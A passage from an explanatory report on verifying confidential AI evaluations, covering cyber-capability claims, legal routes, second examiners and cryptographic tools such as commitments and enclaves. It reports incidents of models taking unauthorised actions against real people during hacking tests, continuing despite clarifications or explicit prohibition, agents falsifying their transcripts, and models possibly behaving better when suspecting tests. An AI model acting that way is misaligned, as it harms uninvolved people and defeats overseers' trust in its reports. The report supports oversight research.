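s + (1 − s)x = 2

If s is one third, x is 2.5, and if s is one half, x is 3. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 for x, then assumed that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods. In that simple model, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of x, or about 4 to 9. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises the figure to perhaps 10, close to the 12 from the informal staff polls.

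The match is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because other reasonable assumptions would give quite different results. Still, anyone can do this kind of check on a redacted report, and a serious mismatch would have been a reason to doubt METR's estimate.

### Epoch AI and the hacking ability of Mythos

Outsiders could check less in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic reported a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus relayed the complaint that nobody else could evaluate the model, and that the test conditions and the role of humans were unclear. Wiblin, who had made an explainer video about the model, answered the question in his title, *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, with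 "50/50".

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and split the claim into two parts: finding a weakness in a program, and working out how to exploit it, for example to crash the program or run the attacker's own code.

The evidence on exploits was strong. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The benchmark scores came from organisations with access to the models, so Epoch could combine them but not rerun the tests on Mythos. One of those organisations, the security company XBOW, did not confirm the details of its test.

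Britain's AI Security Institute supplied some of the best independent evidence. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. According to Epoch, the model completed one of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten.

Part of the disagreement arose because people were judging different checkpoints. Some sceptics had seen scores for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. Several benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the two models. Scores for the April version on harder tests showed a clear gap.

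The evidence on finding flaws was much harder to interpret. Epoch counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it, or about 3.6 times as high, in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in API credits to the search. If the organisations had also spent 3.6 times as much on searching, and the number of flaws rose in proportion to spending, an older model could have produced the same May count.

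Other evidence was mixed. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. In curl, a heavily audited program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it in a large program.

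Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was uncertain. A direct comparison would do more to resolve that uncertainty than another count of flaws. Testers would give the new model and an older one the same code, budget and human help, then count the real flaws and false alarms from each.

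### Results that stand without the model

A software flaw is real or not regardless of which model found it, and the maintainers can check it themselves. Mathematicians can check a proof in the same way. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. He conjectured that the greatest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows more slowly than n^(1+ε), however small the fixed positive number ε. OpenAI announced that its model had found an infinite family of arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed positive number δ.

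Mathematicians can check the proof by OpenAI's model without access to the model or its transcripts, because the proof's validity depends on neither. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, wrote and verified a shorter, simpler and somewhat more general version. They also traced the proof's crucial ideas to earlier mathematical work.

But the proof doesn't show how reliably the model can produce such results. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving any problem of a certain difficulty. If its developer tries 100 such problems, the chance of at least one success is 63%. A model that solves half of them could produce the same proof. To tell the two models apart, a reader would need to know how many problems the developer tried, how many attempts it made at each and how it chose which result to announce.

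The cost and the human contribution are just as hard to see in a finished product. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* presented an attack on HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, and the scheme's designers withdrew it the next day. Their withdrawal is excellent evidence that the attack works, because they had a strong reason to look for a mistake.

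Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview had worked with one researcher for 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000. Cryptographers can't confirm any of that by studying the attack. The researcher may have supplied the decisive idea or only encouragement, and earlier failed projects may have cost far more. Readers also have only the company's word that an AI made the discovery. A complete transcript would answer most of these questions if it came with a log of all the attempts, since a transcript of one success doesn't cover the failures.

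### Legislators and regulators

An outsider who needs unpublished records can ask a legislator to request them. Representative Greg Casar led a demand for information from Anthropic in August 2026, after the company disclosed three security incidents involving its models. In a follow-up letter, his office listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, and Casar wanted to know which models, dates and types of test these covered, whether there had been other incidents, and what the prompts and the models' reasoning showed. Anyone re-analysing Anthropic's review would need these basic facts.

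Unlike a letter from a member of Congress, a committee's subpoena can compel documents and testimony. Mowshowitz backed the writer Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic, partly so Congress could read METR's full report on AI research at the company. A subpoena would give the finding new readers, though the committee might have to keep what it read secret.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, through an API or deeper access, including to source code. Companies that build products on such a model may file complaints about its developer, and a panel of scientists can alert the Commission to serious risks. A researcher who doubts a published score has no comparable right to an investigation. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, so there is little evidence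 of how they work in practice.

California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced models, took effect in January 2026. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law also requires developers to justify redactions in the safety documents it requires, as far as they can without revealing what they redacted. They must keep the unredacted information for five years.

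These provisions are better suited to catching false statements than to settling differences of judgement. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", for example, would be hard to call false when its central estimate was just below two. In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. OpenAI disputed that reading of its framework, so the disagreement was about what the company had promised rather than whether a test result was right.

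### Whistleblowers and courts

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from telling the attorney general or federal authorities about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports.

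California's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. METR's staff are not Anthropic's employees, even if they work on its equipment, so the law does not protect an outside evaluator who finds something alarming. European whistleblower rules are broader and can cover contractors and suppliers. Neither law gives anyone a general right to publish a disputed test result. The attorney general's first yearly summary of whistleblower reports is not due until 2027, so the public can't yet tell how many employees have made reports under the Californian law, or what they reported.

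A court can obtain more evidence than a whistleblower can take from a company. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records, and a judge can enforce the demand. In November 2025, a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations in copyright cases brought by The New York Times and other publishers. But the order served a copyright claim, and the court restricted who could read the conversations.

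Doubting a finding is not usually grounds to sue, but investors may have grounds. American securities law lets them sue over material falsehoods in a prospectus, and Anthropic's prospectus now contains a statement about how close the company is to its threshold. If investors sued over that statement, they could ask for the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

### Protecting people who test released models

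Researchers can test a released model on their own, but the company may close their accounts or threaten to sue if they break its terms of service. Safety research often requires prompts that those terms forbid, such as attempts to get past a safeguard. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for research done in good faith, provided they report flaws responsibly.

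Such a promise is voluntary, and a company could interpret "good faith" narrowly when a result embarrasses it. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that independent bodies help decide who gets access and review suspensions. A law could offer firmer protection, but in 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

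Neither proposal would force a company to hand over anything. Protected researchers could repeat a test on the public model and publish an unwelcome result with less fear, but they still could not query an unreleased checkpoint or read its transcripts.

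## Having a second examiner check under the same confidentiality

A second examiner who accepts the same confidentiality terms can read the evidence and query the model, which outsiders who doubt a finding usually can't do. That examiner repeats the analysis or test and publishes little more than whether the result held. The public still sees none of the evidence, but it no longer has to rely on one team's skill and honesty.

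### How economists certify results on secret data

Economists already have such a system. Many of their studies use tax, wage or health records that the law keeps confidential, so readers and journal referees can't open the data. In France, accredited researchers analyse such records inside a secure data centre called CASD, which doesn't let them take the data away. The French certification agency cascad, which academics founded, checks the results in four steps:

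1. The author sends cascad the paper, the code and instructions for running it.
2. The data centre gives a cascad reviewer access to the same data and software.
3. The reviewer runs the code and compares the output with the tables and figures in the paper.
4. The agency issues a certificate with a rating, which ranges from perfect reproduction to serious discrepancies. The author can show it to a journal.

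The certificate reveals no confidential data. It shows only that the study's code, run on its data, produces the published numbers, so a study with a poor method can still pass. Even so, the agency's founders and their colleagues got exactly the same results only 52% of the time when they reran the code of 168 research teams for *Computational Reproducibility in Finance* (2024).

### What carries over to AI models

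Re-analysis applies here almost unchanged, with the transcripts as the data and the scoring program as the code. A second examiner could have recalculated METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and read the transcripts that METR classified as cheating.

An exact rerun is harder to certify because models vary from run to run, so the examiner has to decide in advance how close the second score must be to the first. A gap that could be due to chance isn't enough to confirm a result, because small tests would then be the easiest to pass. On 25 tasks, for example, scores of 52% and 28% don't differ significantly, yet few readers would call the first score confirmed. A useful certificate would therefore give the number of runs and the largest difference the check could have missed.

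The French system also has an advantage over AI testing because a statistics office has little to gain or lose from a study of wages, whereas an AI developer has a great deal at stake in a finding about its own model. The developer also decides who gets access and whether to keep the checkpoint. The first evaluator may not want to share its test questions with a rival. A journal can refuse to publish a paper without a certificate, but nobody has comparable power over a developer that releases a model without one.

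Testing windows are also usually too short for a second team to work after the first. But the second team could check the findings after the model's release if the developer provides what Charnock and colleagues call stable access to the tested checkpoint.

A second examiner adds most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of confidential findings are wrong, and that the second examiner catches 80% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. About 2% of the findings that pass will be wrong. If the second examiner uses the first one's tools and therefore catches only 40% of the errors, nearly 7% of the findings that pass will be wrong.

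### Two investigations of Claude Mythos 5

The best example of two parties examining the same conduct comes from a July 2026 test of models' hacking abilities by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). During the test, some of the models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed this in August. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. It found no real-world harm.

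The institute had run seven models 122 times in all. It found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Some of the tasks were also faulty, because the instructions barred the model from a network it needed for the intended solution. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

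Both organisations published their analyses on 23 October. Each had its own work to defend, because the institute had designed the test and Anthropic had trained the model. They agreed to let a few researchers on each side read the full transcripts and a larger group read versions without the sensitive details. They discussed their findings during the work, so the agreement between those findings is weaker evidence than if neither had known what the other was finding.

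*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute replayed the most serious transcript. The researchers used compaction, as in the original test, to summarise the record up to just before a key action, and removed wording that falsely described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the person affected was real and had no connection to the test. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another AI model made up the outside world's responses, so nothing reached the internet.

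The researchers ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the harmful conduct in every run. But in separate runs, the researchers asked it directly about the situation. After about four clarifications, it usually answered that continuing would be harmful and out of scope.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs, down from all 25. That is still a worrying result for a clear instruction, and with so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

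Most of the other models also acted against their own answers, though how many did so depended on the question. When asked whether continuing would harm a real person, six of the seven models in the main comparison answered that it would, but often continued anyway. Only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct when the question was simply whether the person was real. A second examiner who had chosen that question would have reported the problem in fewer models.

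Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios with similar temptations. The table shows how often each model took the most serious step.

| Model | Runs | Share reaching the most serious step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
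| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Opus 4.8's rate could be too low because it ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs. GPT-6 Astra's output described the results it received as fabricated in 89% of its runs, and it might behave differently in a setting it treated as real.

Anthropic analysed the most serious transcript in depth and examined the eight other Mythos 5 runs with unauthorised actions. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic rated the case about as serious as another Mythos 5 incident it had described in September. Anthropic thought the model had strayed somewhat less from its task this time, because the model had tried permitted methods first.

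Anthropic and the institute both found that Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models they compared and that newer models did much better. The first finding is especially credible coming from Anthropic, which had no reason to exaggerate it. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while the institute can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected they were being tested.

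By the institute's figures, suspicion of being tested could explain the improvement by itself only if it was nearly universal. Only 2% of Mythos 5's runs included reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment, though the share was much higher for newer Anthropic models. If Mythos 5.1 had the same tendencies as Mythos 5 but never took the most serious step when it was suspicious, it would have had to be suspicious in 99.5% of runs for the rate of that step to fall from 60% to 0.3%. The 0.3% is a single run out of 300, so the true rate could be as high as 1.8%, but even that would require suspicion in 97% of runs. Researchers can count only the runs in which a model voiced suspicion, not those in which it was suspicious without saying so.

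The rates are less certain than the ranking. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that an earlier Anthropic assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% for its predecessor. The institute's figure for Mythos 5.1 was 0.3%, about a hundred times lower. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different scenarios and counted different actions, but they show that two competent examiners can give very different answers about how often Mythos 5.1 misbehaves.

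The institute's check was also not fully independent of Anthropic. The institute used its own version of Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic had published, and relied on Anthropic's Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify the results. If Opus 5 misjudges certain kinds of behaviour, the institute's figures will reflect that error.

Each side also had information that the other lacked. The institute suspects that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish a task, but says it lacks the information to test this. Anthropic has that information, so outsiders would need its help to check the explanation.

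The institute is now giving a third examiner, METR, the transcripts and access it needs for an independent review. Anthropic has separately engaged METR for eight weeks to investigate four earlier incidents of Anthropic's own, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with the investigators. Anthropic had already searched its records for similar cases, using Claude to read 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. It found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. METR could check that negative result by having a different model reread a sample, including some transcripts that the first scan didn't flag.

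### Joint tests by the British and American institutes

The two governments' institutes have worked together on confidential tests since 2024, when they jointly examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. Each institute mostly ran its own tests. This gave the developers a broader picture than one institute could have, but it wasn't replication. If two institutes use different hacking tasks and get different scores, nobody can tell whether one of them made a mistake.

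Also in 2024, the two institutes and their counterpart in Singapore jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, partly to learn how differences in method affect results. Anyone can download that model's weights, so confidentiality was not an obstacle. Such exercises also test the examiners. Institutes that first get matching results on an open model can better interpret a disagreement about a secret one.

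To check findings confidentially, the institutes could go further and exchange test harnesses. The American centre and the British institute would each run the other's tests on the same checkpoint, then publish whether each result held. The main drawback would be the access time required.

### Should the examiner be a government body or a university?

The main argument for government examiners with security clearance is the damage a leak could do. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk from outside access, including theft of the model, stolen credentials and access that persists after the work ends. Every additional examiner is another possible source of a leak. A government can vet its staff, provide secure premises and prosecute people who disclose secrets.

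Some tests also require classified knowledge. An examiner can't judge whether a model gives away a nuclear secret without knowing which facts are secret, and few academics are allowed to know. Anthropic has worked with the US government's nuclear weapons agency for this reason. A government can also give its examiners legal powers, so they don't need an invitation from the developer.

The evidence for these advantages is mixed. Hurel and colleagues excluded government regulators from their study, so it doesn't show that such bodies are safer than private ones. The July incident happened at a government institute. The evaluation partner behind Anthropic's four earlier incidents had also connected models to the internet, in that case by mistake. Keeping a model's weights secure doesn't guarantee that the test environment is secure, whoever runs it.

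Legal standing is also less of an advantage in Britain than it sounds. The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a government department and has no power to demand a model, so it could not insist on testing Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic withheld it. The US government refocused its centre on national security in 2025, so the centre has less reason to spend time on a disputed finding about, say, bias or effects on mental health.

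One reason to use university researchers as second examiners is the variety they add. Charnock and colleagues argue that outside researchers bring different expertise and methods, which reduces the risk of missing a dangerous ability. This matters most when the first examiner found no such ability, because checking that result calls for a different search. Academics also routinely argue in public, and many have no commercial relationship with the developer. If they can query the same model for long enough, the developer can't choose which results the public sees.

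Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that broad access has drawbacks. An examiner who can train the model further or study its safety filters may learn how to defeat those filters. Developers also need staff to supervise each arrangement. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, strict limits on what each person can open, and supervised reading rooms.

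Supporters of academic access sometimes understate how hard it is to preserve independence. A university team that needs a developer's permission to see an unreleased model depends on the developer for access, just as METR does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority.

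Money creates a similar dependence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

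Still, the arrangement could make second examinations much easier. METR and Accenture will both have access comparable to an employee's, and Anthropic is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Another of these organisations could reanalyse the internal data behind METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, without Anthropic having to make anything public. The second team should form its own estimate before it sees METR's, because two evaluators working inside the same company could easily drift towards the same view.

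### Graded access and assurance levels

A compromise is to give different examiners different amounts of access. Hurel and colleagues rate the security risks of six types of access, from sending the model questions to entering the developer's computing systems. They match the risks with safeguards and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and Google supported the project. Their severity ratings are therefore informed judgements that developers helped to shape, rather than measurements of how often leaks occur.

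Charnock and colleagues suggest basing access on how much a model has changed, with black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access for a step change or a release decision that depends on the result. This would also work for second examinations, but the level should depend on the disputed claim as well as the model, since someone who is only checking a score may need only the transcripts.

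The agreement between Anthropic and the AI Security Institute was a simple form of graded access. A second examination could be divided in a similar way. A few cleared examiners would rerun the dangerous tests and check that the redacted transcripts are faithful. A larger group of academics would then score those transcripts and debate what they mean. This would be slower than using one examiner, but the academics wouldn't need to see dangerous details, and the cleared examiners wouldn't make the final decision on how to interpret the results.

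In January 2026, AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI companies, proposed another scale, with four assurance levels that describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the first and lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, with some non-public information, and must take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the highest level, they check continuously, with methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. AVERI recommends the first level as a minimum for all developers of the most advanced AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

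The scale helps compare examiners who are both called independent. A second examination at the first level can catch mistakes, but it can't catch a developer that gives both examiners the same false data. A third examiner at that level wouldn't catch this either. To detect it, the examiners would need deeper access to the original records, or technical proof, for example from a secure enclave.

### What the law requires

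**The European Commission** has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the documents it demands don't show whether the developer has complied, or if it is investigating a serious risk that affects the whole EU. It may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

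The Commission could order a rerun of a disputed test, but it is not required to. It must also protect trade secrets, so it might publish only its conclusion. Even so, the rerun would be a second examination by a body that does not need an invitation from the developer.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, though signing it is a convenient way for developers to show they comply with the law. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have looked for suitable evaluators and found none. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code provides for "appropriate" access for evaluators without specifying what that means in practice.

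Under the code, evaluations should also be reproducible. The first team needs to work in a way that makes the test repeatable, for example by recording its settings, but a developer could comply without a second team repeating it.

Illinois is the first American state to require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo an annual independent audit and publish a summary, starting in 2028. An auditor might repeat a test to check a developer's safety claims, but the law doesn't require it. The published summary also might not make clear whether the auditor reran any tests or only read the company's files.

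None of these rules requires anyone to repeat a particular result. The Illinois audits would be a natural place to start, because the auditor will already be inside the company each year. The auditor could choose a few findings at random, reanalyse the transcripts and state in the summary how many findings held up. If a developer relied on 20 findings and five were wrong, a random sample of three would include at least one wrong finding 60% of the time. The developer must not know in advance which findings the auditor will choose.

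## Proving how a test was run without revealing the model

Cryptography can make it harder for a developer to deceive examiners with false data, without exposing the model's weights or the test questions. The simplest method is a commitment, which lets others check later that a file has not changed. Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs go further by providing evidence of how a computer produced a result.

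### Commitments

A hash function is a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called its hash or fingerprint. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its fingerprint or to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

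An evaluator can publish the fingerprint of a confidential report now, as a commitment, and open that commitment in two years by publishing the report. Anyone can then hash the report and compare the result with the fingerprint. If they match, the evaluator hasn't changed a word of the report since publishing the fingerprint.

A plain fingerprint doesn't protect content that people can guess. Suppose the file contains only a whole-number score from 0 to 100. There are just 101 possible files, so anyone can hash them all in an instant and see which one matches. To prevent this, the evaluator joins a long random value r to the message m before hashing:

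C = H(r ‖ m)

Here H is the hash function, ‖ means "followed by" and C is the commitment. The evaluator publishes C and keeps r secret. If r is 128 random bits long, someone trying to guess the score from C would have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values of r to try for each possible score. At a trillion guesses a second, that would take about ten billion billion years. To open the commitment, the evaluator publishes r and m, and anyone can recompute C.

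### Anthropic's fingerprints of undisclosed flaws

Anthropic used commitments when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead lists the fingerprints of 15 documents. These include two attacks on web browsers, a way past a phone's lock screen, and three reports on flaws in cryptography software. Anthropic promised to replace each fingerprint with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. A July copy of the post still showed all 15 as fingerprints, but they weren't necessarily overdue, because the period for each flaw starts only when Anthropic reports it.

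Anthropic has since made this routine. Its disclosure dashboard listed 7,349 commitments as of 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each is the fingerprint of a record in a fixed format, because even an extra space would change the fingerprint. The record includes the project, the flaw's location, a technical description and steps to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic doesn't list a random value among the contents, but nobody is likely to guess such a long description word for word. Once the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the record so that anyone can check it against the fingerprint. The flaws it has made public include one in OpenSSL, which much of the internet uses for encryption.

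An opened commitment shows that Anthropic had the document by the time it published the fingerprint. If the maintainers confirm the flaw, that is strong evidence that Anthropic knew about a real problem by then. But this doesn't show whether an AI found the flaw or how much people helped. An unopened commitment shows much less. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files behind their fingerprints could be empty.

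Readers also need a reliable date. The commitment dates on Anthropic's dashboard come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the fingerprint. A copy of the page archived by someone else is better evidence. An evaluator should therefore post its fingerprints somewhere it can't edit them later.

A dishonest evaluator could make 101 commitments, one for each possible score, and open only the most convenient one. Readers therefore need to know how many commitments the evaluator made. Anthropic keeps every fingerprint on its list and marks the ones it withdraws, which makes selective opening easier to notice. But readers can't use the list to detect a failure that Anthropic never entered.

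Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly objected in April that the public had seen spectacular successes but didn't know how often the model had flagged sound code. Anthropic has since partly answered this. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. The rate may be lower among the rest, since the programme prioritises the most serious findings. The commitments don't help anyone check the 94.2% figure.

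### What a confidential evaluator could commit to

Before a test, an evaluator could commit to its tasks, its scoring rules and the result that would change its conclusion. It then couldn't quietly choose a more convenient rule after seeing the scores. After the test, it could commit to the transcripts, so anyone re-analysing them later would know they were the ones the evaluator had scored.

The evaluator can hash each transcript separately, with its own random value, and then commit to the full list of hashes. This lets the evaluator reveal one harmless transcript and prove that it was on the list without revealing others, such as a transcript about pathogens.

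A commitment protects a record only against later changes. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own transcripts in July, and hashing those files afterwards would have preserved the false entries. The hashing should therefore happen as the agents act, on a computer they can't reach. The evaluator should also get the developer's permission before publishing the hashes, because even a properly made commitment, which reveals nothing about the results, may reveal that a confidential test took place.

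### How an enclave shows what it is running

A commitment can't prove that a transcript came from a real run of the model, because someone could have typed the transcript by hand. A secure enclave can provide better evidence, because the computer's hardware signs a record of the software that produced the output.

Normally, whoever controls a computer can read its memory and change its programs. In an enclave, the chip encrypts the memory with a temporary key that software can't read out. The manufacturer also builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign statements about itself. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how outsiders can use these features to decide whether to trust an enclave with their data:

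1. **Measure the software.** As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the program that will run the test.
2. **Sign the measurements.** The chip signs a report containing all the hashes. This is the attestation. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip.
3. **Rebuild the software.** A hash alone doesn't tell anyone what a program does. The software's developers therefore publish the source code and make the build reproducible, which means that anyone who builds the program gets exactly the same file and the same hash.
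4. **Compare, then release the data.** Each participant checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones they expected. They also send a fresh random number that must appear in the report, so nobody can reuse an old one. Only if everything matches do they send their data, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it.

If a developer adds a line to the test software that copies the questions to another computer, the hash changes, and the evaluator notices the mismatch and withholds the questions. But if the line was already in the version the evaluator approved, the hash will match. An attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe, so someone still has to read the code.

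Participants must also trust the chip's manufacturer, because the lowest layers of software are secret and nobody else can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues argue that the manufacturer and the cloud company would have to collude to break the protection. Their argument assumes the hardware has no exploitable flaws, but *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites several published attacks on enclaves. Attestation lets participants refuse to use a version with a known weakness, but it can't protect them from a flaw that only an attacker knows about.

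### The Attestable Audits prototype

Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, designed a system for testing a secret model with secret questions. The model's owner and the auditor each send encrypted files to an enclave, which runs the test. The enclave publishes a single overall result in a public log, with an attestation that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. Without seeing the model or the questions, readers can confirm that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test.

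A prototype of this method ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. The model was given 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering exam questions, summaries and toxic conversations. The prototype couldn't use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs large models, and memory was tight, so it used model weights compressed to four bits each. The table compares the enclave with two ordinary set-ups.

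| | Compressed model in the enclave | Compressed model on the same number of processor cores, no enclave | Uncompressed model on a GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Time for 100,000 tokens | 15 hours | 14 hours | 8 minutes |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

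The enclave itself didn't noticeably change the model's answers. On the exam questions, the compressed model scored 51.4% inside the enclave and 52.6% outside it, a gap that chance could easily produce with 500 questions.

Cost was a bigger problem. The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as the GPU. (The multiple of 21.7 that Schnabl and colleagues give for GPUs compares the GPU with the ordinary processor outside the enclave.) This was affordable for a few hundred short questions, but at the prototype's speed, one of the British institute's 100-million-token attempts at a simulated network attack would take about 20 months.

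Most of the overhead came from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected that using GPUs with enclave protection might reduce it to about fivefold.

Compression also makes the result weaker evidence about the original model. The enclave can attest that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike. In this experiment, the compressed model wrote worse summaries. An auditor who tested only the compressed version could miss an ability that the original has.

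To avoid relying on one manufacturer, the participants could repeat the test on several companies' enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the result more credible but the secrets less safe. If each of three types of enclave had an independent 5% chance of a hidden flaw, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in 8,000, so a result that all three confirmed would be very hard to fake. But the chance that at least one was flawed would be about 14%, and one flawed enclave may be enough to leak the weights or the questions.

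### The double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced a test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. The evaluator couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the evaluator's questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). With an ordinary API, the evaluator has to trust the developer not to keep the questions.

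AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused questions from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore's context. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Anthropic and the British institute had tried the method in 2024, but with the old model GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset, both public.

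Trask and colleagues divide the procedure into seven steps:

1. The model's owner prepares the weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator prepares the questions and any code for the test.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. The only special power this gives them is the ability to switch it off.
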